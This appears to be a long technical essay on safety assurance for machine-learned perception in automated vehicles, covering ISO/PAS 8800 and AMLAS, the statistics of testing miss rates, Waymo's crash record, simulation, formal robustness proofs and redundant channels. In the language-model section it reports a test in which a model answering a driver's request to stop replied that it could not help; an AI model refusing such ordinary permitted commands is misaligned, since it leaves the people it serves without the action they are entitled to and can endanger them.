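According to ISO's table of contents, the data set life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 runs from safety analysis and requirements through design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. In the safety analysis, developers look for gaps in the data that could make the model violate a safety requirement. They must also be able to trace each data requirement to the safety requirement behind it. If cars later miss stop signs in heavy rain, for example, the developers can find out which data requirement was too weak, change it and collect new images.

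Hawkins used about 52,000 camera images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign. The developer set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. There were five data requirements:

| Property | Requirement | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the vehicle's own camera | Used images from another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
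| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removed images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | Trained the labelling staff and checked random samples |
| Balance | Equal numbers of samples for every sign in the UK's 2016 regulations | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the many speed limit signs |
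| Completeness | Samples for each viable combination of the conditions in the robustness requirement | Found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

The completeness requirement is hard to meet. The six features allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, but 52,000 images in 43 classes average only about 1,200 per class. Even if every stop sign image showed a different combination, a class of average size would leave more than 500 combinations without an image. The developer may exclude combinations that hardly occur, such as strong sun glare in thick fog. However, the example does not explain how to decide which combinations are viable, so the developer could easily exclude the difficult cases.

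The developer filled the gaps by altering existing images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. People then checked random samples of the generated images for relevance and accuracy. Skoglund and colleagues go further, saying that developers should validate the whole process that generates synthetic data and correlate its output with real data. Human reviewers can miss problems because synthetic rain can look real to a person and still affect a network differently from real rain. Comparing the detector's errors in real and synthetic rain of similar strength would be a better check.

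### German images for British roads

Stop signs in Germany and the UK are both red octagons with the word "STOP", so a model may learn what a British stop sign looks like from German images. But those images are much weaker evidence that the detector will work on British roads.

The balance requirement covers every sign in the British regulations, but a German collection cannot include signs that exist only in Britain, and removing German signs does not add them. Merging the wildlife warnings mostly changes the requirement rather than satisfying it, because the model no longer has to tell those signs apart.

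The surroundings differ too. British traffic drives on the left, so roadside signs tend to appear on the other side of the image. The developer could mirror the German images, but that would reverse the lettering. False detections are a bigger worry, since anything that is not a stop sign could cause one, including shopfronts, advertisements and other road signs. A low false-detection rate in Germany is weak evidence of how the model will handle British objects it has never seen.

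In a footnote, Hawkins notes that representative images should match both the type of camera and its mounting position on the vehicle. The reported check covers the camera's performance and resolution but not its position. Hawkins mentions no British images, even for verification. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the German data, and extending that claim to the UK would require a test with the vehicle's own camera on British roads. The German images could still help with training.

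### Choosing and verifying the model

The developer started with a YOLO ("you only look once") detector from an autonomous truck and continued training it on the new images, a technique called transfer learning. Hawkins considered the driving scenes similar enough to justify this, although a truck's camera may sit at a very different height. A development log records this choice and the reasons for it, so that an assessor can question them later.

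Training produced many candidate models. The developer tested them on the internal test data, kept those that met the performance and robustness requirements, and looked for a Pareto optimal one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other candidate misses fewer signs without also raising more false alarms. Several models usually qualify, so someone has to decide how many more false alarms to accept for one fewer missed sign. That decision depends on how the vehicle reacts to each error, and the log should contain the reasoning.

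Picking the best of many candidates on the same test images biases the result, because some of the winner's advantage will be luck. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore separates verification from development. In the example, people who had not worked on the model created the verification data. They included images at the extremes of each range and combinations that domain experts considered hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. They altered existing images where real ones were not available.

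Hawkins expected fog to be particularly difficult for the vehicle's camera. The detector was meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. To test this, the developer used DeepCert, a method that increases a disturbance until the model no longer meets its target. The selected model kept an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

This result is hard to interpret. The robustness requirement extends to "high" fog, but Hawkins does not relate the haze level of 0.5 to that grade or to visibility in metres. If high fog corresponds to a haze level above 0.5, the model fails the requirement. There are also no results for human drivers to compare it with, and none for rain, glare or the other features.

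After such a failure, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle where the AI system does not meet its requirements. The developer can then collect more data or change the design, or the two teams can agree to restrict the vehicle to lighter fog, in which case it would need a way to recognise when the fog is too thick.

Hawkins describes the resulting safety argument as compelling. That seems fair for its structure, which lets an assessor find the weak points fairly quickly. But the evidence in the example would not be enough to justify putting the detector on the road, and Hawkins expects a full development to repeat each phase many times.

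### AMLAS and the annex of ISO/TS 5083

The example closely follows Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that Hawkins and others at York developed for several industries. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Paterson and colleagues provide a template for the safety argument at each stage. The first template contains the claim that a component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment, with blanks for the component, the requirements and the environment.

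The templates also make assumptions visible, including the assumption that the vehicle-level analysis has identified the right requirements. If it has not, the developer can complete every later stage correctly and still produce an unsafe detector.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out the activities and work products a developer needs, including some for software tools and for monitoring after release. AMLAS complements it by giving more help with connecting them into an argument. The BSI example and Paterson and colleagues' paper share an author, the same requirements and the same mAP target, so their agreement is not independent support for those numbers.

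Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, name three limitations of AMLAS. Good evidence is complex and expensive to produce, the method concentrates on development and does not fully address systems that continue to learn, and much of the work is manual. Manual work is a serious drawback for companies that retrain their models often, because each new model may need fresh evidence throughout the argument. The group, which includes an employee of the self-driving company Wayve, proposes its own framework.

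ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), also known as ISO/TS 5083, covers work at the level of the whole vehicle, including the choice of acceptable risk, the safety requirements for an ADS and the validation of the finished system. The acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would come from this kind of analysis. Annex B of ISO/TS 5083, about 17 pages long, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The annex is informative, meaning that it gives guidance but adds no requirements, so it does not set a binding detection rate either.

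### Numbers the developer has to choose

None of the figures in the stop-sign example come from ISO/PAS 8800. The specification discusses how to design metrics and thresholds, and one of its annexes lists typical performance metrics, but the developer has to choose the values and justify them.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how many choices this can involve. They continued their motorway example, in which a car wrongly offers hands-free driving outside its ODD, and turned one safety requirement into nine more detailed ones. These include:

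- at least 99% correct decisions about whether the car is inside its ODD, with no more than one wrong decision in ten hours
- accuracy that differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas
- a driver alert and controlled braking, requested within 100 milliseconds if the confidence score falls below 0.80
- an update of the HD map at least every 24 hours, or a check against stored map data, before the system may drive fully by itself.

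Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept and do not derive the numbers. The two limits on wrong decisions are hard to reconcile. The component has to calculate its confidence at least five times per second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours. If each result counts as a decision, 99% accuracy permits 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit permits one. Perhaps the one-error limit counts longer episodes instead of single results, but the requirement would have to specify this. An assessor who only checked that every property had a number would miss the problem.

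They also suggest a way to correct badly chosen thresholds. The developer measures performance in many test scenarios, estimates the resulting risk and compares it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developer tightens a threshold, perhaps raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.85, and tests again. This links the component's score to harm on the road, which the mAP target in the stop sign example does not do convincingly. However, the developer still chooses the target, and a higher confidence threshold may trigger more unnecessary alerts and braking.

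ISO/PAS 8800 lets each company choose its own thresholds, which suits a specification that covers everything from battery estimates to pedestrian detection. But two companies can follow it and accept very different rates of missed signs. A certificate of conformity would be of limited use to a buyer who could not see the thresholds and the reasons for them.

The scope leaves another gap because, according to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, although developers may use it as a reference where no specialised guidance exists. A learned model that extracts stop signs from survey images for a map is therefore out of scope, even if the vehicle later relies on the map to stop.

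### Large language models in vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 allows any AI method, but its data life cycle suits models the developer trains for a particular task. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, fit it less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examined proposals to use them to control cars. A carmaker that buys such a model usually cannot inspect or choose its training data, so it cannot produce much of the evidence that Hawkins' developer collected.

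Feakins and colleagues, who include an engineer at Jaguar Land Rover, also consider the specification too brief on value alignment, which is whether a system behaves in line with human values and intentions. They judge its suggested measures, such as adversarial testing and an ethical framework, incomplete for language models in vehicles.

They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns spoken requests into driving commands, by giving four language models 30 commands each under laboratory conditions. When the driver asked the car to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not help with the request. It was the fastest of the four models, averaging 1.8 seconds between speech and command. A car at 50 km/h travels about 25 metres in that time. The slowest response, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 105 seconds.

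The test shows that such failures can happen but does not measure how often. All four models now have successors, which may respond faster and refuse less often, but the carmaker would still lack access to the training data, so the evidence problem would remain. AMLAS does not solve this problem either, because Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers.

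### The revision under way

ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision and is turning it into a series of full international standards. ISO had planned a second publicly available specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), but abandoned it in March 2026. Two new projects are on its work programme. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain the safety lifecycle and general requirements for any AI technology, leaving machine learning and worked applications to later parts.

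Two companion technical reports have been in preparation since June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The report on metrics could help developers avoid weak measures such as a single mAP target, although ISO technical reports provide information rather than requirements. All four projects are at an early stage, so a developer starting work on a stop sign detector now will have to use the 2024 edition.

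## Showing by test and proof that a perception model rarely fails

A developer who sets a limit of, say, one missed stop sign in 1,000 still has to show that the detector meets it. The obvious method is to drive past many signs and count the misses. Simple probability gives the number of signs needed, which is manageable for a limit like this one but enormous for the failure rates that matter most in road safety.

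### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a detector misses each sign with probability p, and each sign is an independent trial. The detector then gets past n signs without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, n has to be so large that a detector at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the test needs about 3/p trials without a failure.

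| Claim, with 95% confidence | Test without a single failure |
|---|---|
| At most one missed sign in 1,000 | 2,995 signs |
| At most 10^-7 failures per hour | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| At most 10^-8 failures per hour | 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years |
| At most 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles | 272 million miles |
| At most 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles | 294 million miles |

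The first test is quite practical. At the earlier example's rate of 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles, a car would need to drive about 15,000 miles to complete it.

The two hourly rates are the ISO 26262 targets for ASIL C and ASIL D. They apply to random hardware failures, whose rates engineers calculate from the known failure rates of electronic parts rather than measure over centuries of driving. No standard sets an hourly failure rate for a learned model, so a developer who applies one of these targets to a detector has to justify the choice.

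The death rates describe American traffic as a whole. NHTSA (2026) estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reported the agency's figure of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. As human drivers get safer, a driverless car needs more miles to show that it matches them.

Passing the test means that a detector at the limit or worse would have failed at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the detector has a 95% chance of being good enough. Good detectors can also fail. One that misses a sign in 3,000, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of getting past 2,995 signs without a miss. To pass nine times out of ten, a detector would have to be about 30 times better than the limit.

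A test that allows some misses takes longer. It needs about 4.7/p trials if it allows one miss and 6.3/p if it allows two. The tester has to choose the number of allowed misses beforehand, because extending the test after every miss gives a poor detector extra chances to pass.

### The classic results

Aviation researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or about ten billion hours between failures. Testing one copy of the software would take more than a million years, on average, to produce the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

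Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's reliability from how much it improved with each earlier bug fix. Perception teams work in a similar way when they collect missed signs, add the images to the training data and retrain. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix and less than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs very rarely cause failures. A learned model may do worse than this calculation suggests, since retraining can bring back old errors.

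Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also argued, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that dependability requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what developers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) showed that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, and warned that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Measurement seems possible for perception too. A stop sign detector can fail often enough for a test to measure its miss rate, even if nobody can measure the resulting death rate before release. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, recommends probabilistic testing, most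 strongly at its highest safety level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to cars, using the American rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
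|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The second row is much larger than the first because a precise estimate requires counting many failures. To estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a test must record about 96 deaths, which is (1.96/0.20)^2. The third row assumes a test that would detect a real improvement of 20% four times out of five. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, the three tests for deaths would take about 12.5, 400 and 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release.

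### What driverless fleets have shown

Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock's failure-free test requires. If none of those miles had involved a death, we could be 95% confident that the fatality rate was below about 1.10 per 100 million miles, the national average for 2025. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

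For less severe outcomes the evidence is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |

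Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. But the human benchmark depends on several choices, including correcting for injury crashes that people did not report to the police and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Empty cars may also lower Waymo's injury rate, since nobody inside can get hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by a similar amount.

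The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 977 incidents that companies operating Level 4 vehicles had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. The researchers excluded about a quarter, for example because the car was in a parking garage or a person was driving. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the remaining incidents, 22% met or possibly met that test. Only Waymo had published enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. Its driverless cars had a police-reportable crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

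In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The whole comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different outcomes and periods, and IIHS did not weight the human benchmark by neighbourhood, which may have made Waymo look worse in a dense city. The size of the gap shows how much the benchmark and the choice of outcome matter. Both analyses strongly suggest that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets they use.

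### Why a good fleet record does not certify the detector

A fleet's crash rate depends on its cars, maps, remote staff and other road users together. If the camera misses a stop sign, the map may supply it, lidar may detect a crossing car, or the junction may be empty. The miss then does not appear in the crash statistics.

Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars pass 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles and that one missed sign in 10,000 leads to a crash with an airbag deployment. The cars would have passed about 54 million signs so far. A detector that missed one in 1,000 would have missed 54,000 of them, leading to about five such crashes. Waymo reports 12 airbag crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 241. Its excellent record at junctions therefore can't be used to distinguish a detector that misses one sign in 1,000 from one that misses hardly any.

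Another difficulty is that the miles come from many different models. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. Pooling is sensible for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but a certificate usually concerns a particular version, and the newest one may account for only a small part of the total.

The record also covers only certain roads. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it serves get no appreciable snow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Whatever part perception played in those incidents, a good average on city streets had not ruled out a specific weakness elsewhere. A carmaker that bought the same detector but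 mounted the camera at a different height would have even less reason to rely on the record.

Waymo uses its safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and treats these crash statistics as a check afterwards.

### What breaks the calculation

The 3/p formula seems to suit a detector better than a whole car, because signs are common and each one is a trial. But the trials have to be independent and resemble real road conditions, and the model has to stay the same.

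Counting frames instead of signs breaks the first condition, since a detector that misses a faded sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per sign and r is the correlation between them. With 20 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 16.2, so 3,000 frames count as only about 185 independent trials. A test without a miss would then support an upper limit on the miss rate of roughly 1.6% instead of 0.1%. Driving past the same 100 signs 30 times has a similar effect, because the test would mostly show that the detector can recognize those 100 signs.

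A test set that differs from real road conditions can be misleading at any size. Suppose a detector passes 3,000 signs in good weather without a miss, but 2% of the signs on its future routes are covered in snow and it misses one in ten of those. Its overall miss rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the limit, and testing it on more signs in good weather would not reveal this.

Random sampling from the right roads only partly solves that problem. If snow partially hides 1% of signs, a random test of 3,000 signs contains about 30 of them. Detecting all 30 shows only that the miss rate for such signs is below about 9.5%. A certificate based on the average miss rate could therefore cover a car that regularly misses signs in winter.

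Strictly speaking, 2,995 signs without a miss are evidence about only one set of weights, so the count restarts after any change to the model, including retraining. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, so a team that submits 14 such detectors has a better than even chance that at least one passes. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one in the report passed.

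The reference data can also be wrong. If the people who label the test images miss one sign in 500, often the same faded signs that the detector misses, the test cannot support a claim that the detector misses only one in 1,000.

### Sorting the road into classes

Developers can drive fewer test miles by looking for difficult situations instead of waiting for them. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a guide from 11 companies including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, includes equivalence classes among its test methods. An equivalence class is a group of situations that should challenge the system in the same way, such as stop signs at night in heavy rain.

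To show that a detector misses at most 1% of snow-covered signs, a team needs to test it on about 300 of them without a miss. If only one sign in 100 is snow-covered, the team would have to drive about 150,000 miles at random to find that many. It might need only a few hundred miles in a snowy town or on a proving ground.

Such a test bounds the failure rate only within each class. To get an overall rate, the developer has to weight each class's rate by its share of signs, which is itself an estimate. Each class also needs its own 3/p trials, so testing 20 classes with a limit of 1% in each takes about 6,000 signs. Most importantly, the method doesn't cover a class that nobody thought of.

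Waymo's crash data gives an idea of how much classes can differ. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had, but the reduction was 96% for crashes with other vehicles at junctions and only 48% for front-to-rear crashes.

### Replaying recordings

Reprocessing means running a new version of the perception component on sensor data from earlier drives. Engineers can spread the work across thousands of computers and repeat a drive overnight. Recordings contain real light, dirt and sensor noise, so the results are good evidence of what the new model would have detected on those drives. They are weaker evidence for the vehicle as a whole, because if the new model would have made the car brake earlier, the recording cannot show what the camera would have seen next.

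Butler and Finelli calculated how much it helps to run tests faster than inputs arrive in normal use. A system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their target. A system that receives one input per day needs 1.32 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. A perception model is like the first system. They also pointed out that testers have to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

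This second obstacle is more serious for perception. At ten frames per second, the 30 million hours needed for a claim of 10^-7 failures per hour contain about a trillion frames, and each needs a reliable label. Driving data is also scarce. At an average of 25 mph, all of Waymo's driverless miles come to about 11 million hours. Reprocessing is more useful for checking that a new version still handles known difficult cases, and for measuring miss rates on signs with surveyed positions.

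### Simulation and the gap to real images

In simulation, a developer can create any number of stop signs hidden behind trees. The position of every sign is already recorded in the simulator, so the images can be labeled automatically. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its driving system. The system avoided all of the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is impressive evidence about how the system responds to dangerous traffic. It would be evidence about camera perception only if the simulator also produced images that affect the network as real ones do.

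Simulated images that look reasonable to a person can differ from photographs in ways that matter a great deal to a network. Tsai, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation*, trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. When trained on images from a video game, it scored 36.6% on photographs of real European streets. The same kind of network scored 65.1% when trained on real photographs. Their method for adapting the network to real images raised the lower score to 42.4%. Simulators have become more realistic since then, and training on artificial images is not quite the same as testing on them.

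The developer therefore has to measure the gap for the detector in question, for example by rebuilding real scenes in the simulator and comparing the results sign by sign. The real miss rate cannot exceed the simulated miss rate plus the share of signs that the detector finds in simulation but misses in reality. By the 3/p formula, the developer needs about 3,000 matched pairs without such a disagreement to show that this share is below one in 1,000. Even a billion simulated signs cannot support a stricter limit than this comparison allows. The comparison also holds only for conditions like those in the matched scenes, and a simulator that does not model dirt on the lens cannot reproduce misses caused by dirt.

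### Using what the developer already believes

The 3/p formula does not use anything known before the test, such as the results of earlier versions. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with the test results. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a detector misses no more than one sign in 10,000. For the remaining 10%, a cautious assessor could assume the worst case, a miss rate just above the limit of one in 1,000. After 830 signs without a miss, less than a third of the usual 2,995, the probability that the detector exceeds the limit falls to 5%.

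The saving comes entirely from the prior belief. If the engineers should have been only 50% sure, the same 830 signs leave a 32% probability that the detector exceeds the limit, and reaching 5% takes 3,270 signs. With no prior preference among failure rates, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines what one can safely conclude from an expert's claim about a failure probability and the expert's confidence in it. If an expert is 99% confident that a detector misses fewer than one sign in 100,000, the remaining 1% of doubt means, in the worst case, that the detector misses every sign. The probability of missing the next sign could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01,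 or about 1%. The doubt contributes about a thousand times more to this total than the claimed miss rate does. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 in this way requires more than 99.9% confidence, which is hard to justify for a network that nobody can interpret.

Bayesian arguments are most convincing when the prior rests on something measurable, such as how often the same team's earlier versions met their targets in use. An assessor should also check how much the conclusion changes under a more pessimistic prior.

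### Counting the errors that matter

Most detection errors are harmless. Missing a pedestrian 100 metres away behind a fence matters much less than missing one stepping off the kerb. A safety-weighted metric gives more weight to errors that could change what the car does, or counts only those. The 3/p formula stays the same, but the definition of a failure now takes into account whether an error could affect the car's behaviour. A detector with many harmless misses can then pass a test that allows no failures, and a good average no longer masks a few dangerous misses.

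Weighting crashes by severity matters because a count that treats them all alike mostly measures minor damage. Across Waymo's cities, 41% of the collisions it had to report changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

The opposite approach is to count milder events because they are more frequent. Kalra and Paddock's failure-free test requires 1.6 million miles for crashes, compared with 275 million for deaths. But estimating deaths from crashes requires an assumption about how often a crash leads to a death. In Waymo's comparison, roughly 6% of human drivers' injury crashes involved a serious injury or death, compared with under 2% for Waymo's cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo would have overestimated its serious crashes. The same ratio could underestimate them for another system, for example one that braked reliably in slow traffic but sometimes missed a stop sign at speed.

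The weights need their own justification before the test, because a developer who has already seen the misses can easily find reasons why most of them did not matter.

### What a robustness proof states

Formal verification replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined set. For an image classifier, the usual property to prove is local robustness, which means that the classifier gives a particular image the same label as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, ε.

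A toy network with two neurons shows how such a proof works. The original image has two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.4. The first neuron adds the pixels, and the second subtracts the second pixel from the first, replacing a negative result with zero. The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and the network reports a stop sign if the score exceeds 0.5. For the original image, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

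| Allowed change per pixel | First neuron, at least | Second neuron, at most | Score, at least | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Proved |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Not proved |

The proof in the first row covers infinitely many images with a few additions, which no test could do. In the second row, the proof fails even though the property is true. There, the score always equals twice the second pixel, so it cannot fall below 0.6. The simple method cannot prove this because it allows the first neuron to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest. Verification tools use tighter bounds or split the problem into cases according to which neurons are zero. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For common types of network, the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

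The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares such tools every year. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes problems of very different sizes. The networks in one set, for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each have only five inputs and 300 neurons. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million weights, but some of its problems allow a change to only a single pixel, so size alone is a poor guide to what a tool can prove.

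One group of problems, on German traffic signs, used three simplified networks, three images for each, and five values of ε from 1 to 15 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. These networks classify small images that already show a sign, which is much easier than finding signs in a full camera frame. The figures are three years old, and current tools may well handle larger networks, but they would still prove the same kind of statement.

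That statement is much narrower than "the car recognises pedestrians". The proof covers countless images, but almost all of them look like the same photograph to a person. When a pedestrian in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel in front of a white wall, the scene hardly changes, but some pixels go from nearly black to nearly white, which is far more than 15 brightness levels. A different coat, pose or street changes thousands of pixels at once.

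A robust answer can also be wrong. If the network labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, a tool may prove that it does so under every small disturbance of the image. Proofs for 10,000 test images also do not cover any other image, so the developer still has to sample images and estimate how often the property holds.

Proving that a network detects every pedestrian would require a mathematical description of all images that contain one, which is the grounding problem again. With such a description, it might be possible to detect pedestrians without machine learning. Researchers can precisely describe some changes to an image, such as rotation, a change in brightness or a simple model of fog, and prove that a network is robust to them. Like simulation results, these proofs apply to real driving only as far as the description matches real conditions.

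Formal verification is more promising when inputs have a physical meaning. If a small network's inputs are the distance and speed of the car ahead, an engineer can specify what it should do, and a tool can check every combination in a given range. For a camera-based detector, a robustness proof can rule out one kind of weakness around particular images, but tests must still provide the evidence that the detector finds stop signs and pedestrians.

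## Monitors and second channels around a learned model

Tests and proofs can rarely show that a perception model is good enough to meet an ASIL D requirement alone. Engineers usually add a simpler component beside the model and assign the strict requirement to that component. It may be a second channel, which does the same job by other means, or a monitor, which checks the model and raises an alarm when something seems wrong.

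### Splitting an ASIL

In a procedure that ISO 26262 calls ASIL decomposition, developers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to independent parts of the system. They may then develop each part to a lower ASIL. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), ASIL D can become two ASIL B parts, and ASIL C can become an A and a B. If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the values of the two parts add up to the value of the original requirement. The standard also permits splitting D into D and QM, which counts as 0.

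A driverless car might have an ASIL D requirement to stop at stop signs. If that requirement is split between two ASIL B channels, each channel must be able to meet it alone, so that the car still stops if the other fails. The lower ASIL allows less rigorous development, but the hardware must still meet the failure-rate targets for ASIL D.

Splitting an ASIL D requirement into two ASIL B requirements still leaves the learned model with an ASIL B requirement, and Part 6 of the standard fits a neural network badly at every ASIL. Only a split into D and QM frees the network from the standard's software requirements, and the other part must then meet ASIL D in full. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) suggests pairing a network that has an ASIL D task with a monitor developed to, for example, ASIL B. Under the standard's rules for splitting requirements, this pair can meet ASIL D only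 if the network also reaches ASIL B.

Decomposition also deals only with malfunctions, but two channels can both work as built and still miss the same snow-covered sign. The counterpart for SOTIF is to derive a miss-rate target for each channel from one target for the pair. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that this can reduce the test effort only if the channels share no failure modes, such as the same functional insufficiency.

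### Two channels that each miss one sign in 1,000

Suppose a car stops if either of two channels detects a sign, and each channel misses one sign in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same sign with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A developer who could rely on that independence would need about 3,000 signs to test each channel, instead of three million to test the pair.

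Now suppose that some of the misses have a common cause that always defeats both channels. The pair's miss rate is then roughly that share times 0.001, plus a small remainder for coincidences:

| Share of each channel's misses with a common cause | Signs that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If just 1% of each network's misses have a common cause, both networks miss the same object 11 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. Two networks trained on similar data probably share far more than 1% of their misses. If the training images contain no stop signs half covered in snow, both networks may miss such a sign, even if their architectures differ. Both may also learn the same mistakes from the same wrong labels.

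Two channels can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when no shared cause defeats both every time. Suppose 1% of signs have snow on them, and each channel misses one in ten of those signs and no others. Each channel then misses one sign in 1,000 overall. If the two channels' misses among snowy signs are independent, both miss one snowy sign in 100, or one sign in 10,000 overall. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only one in a million.

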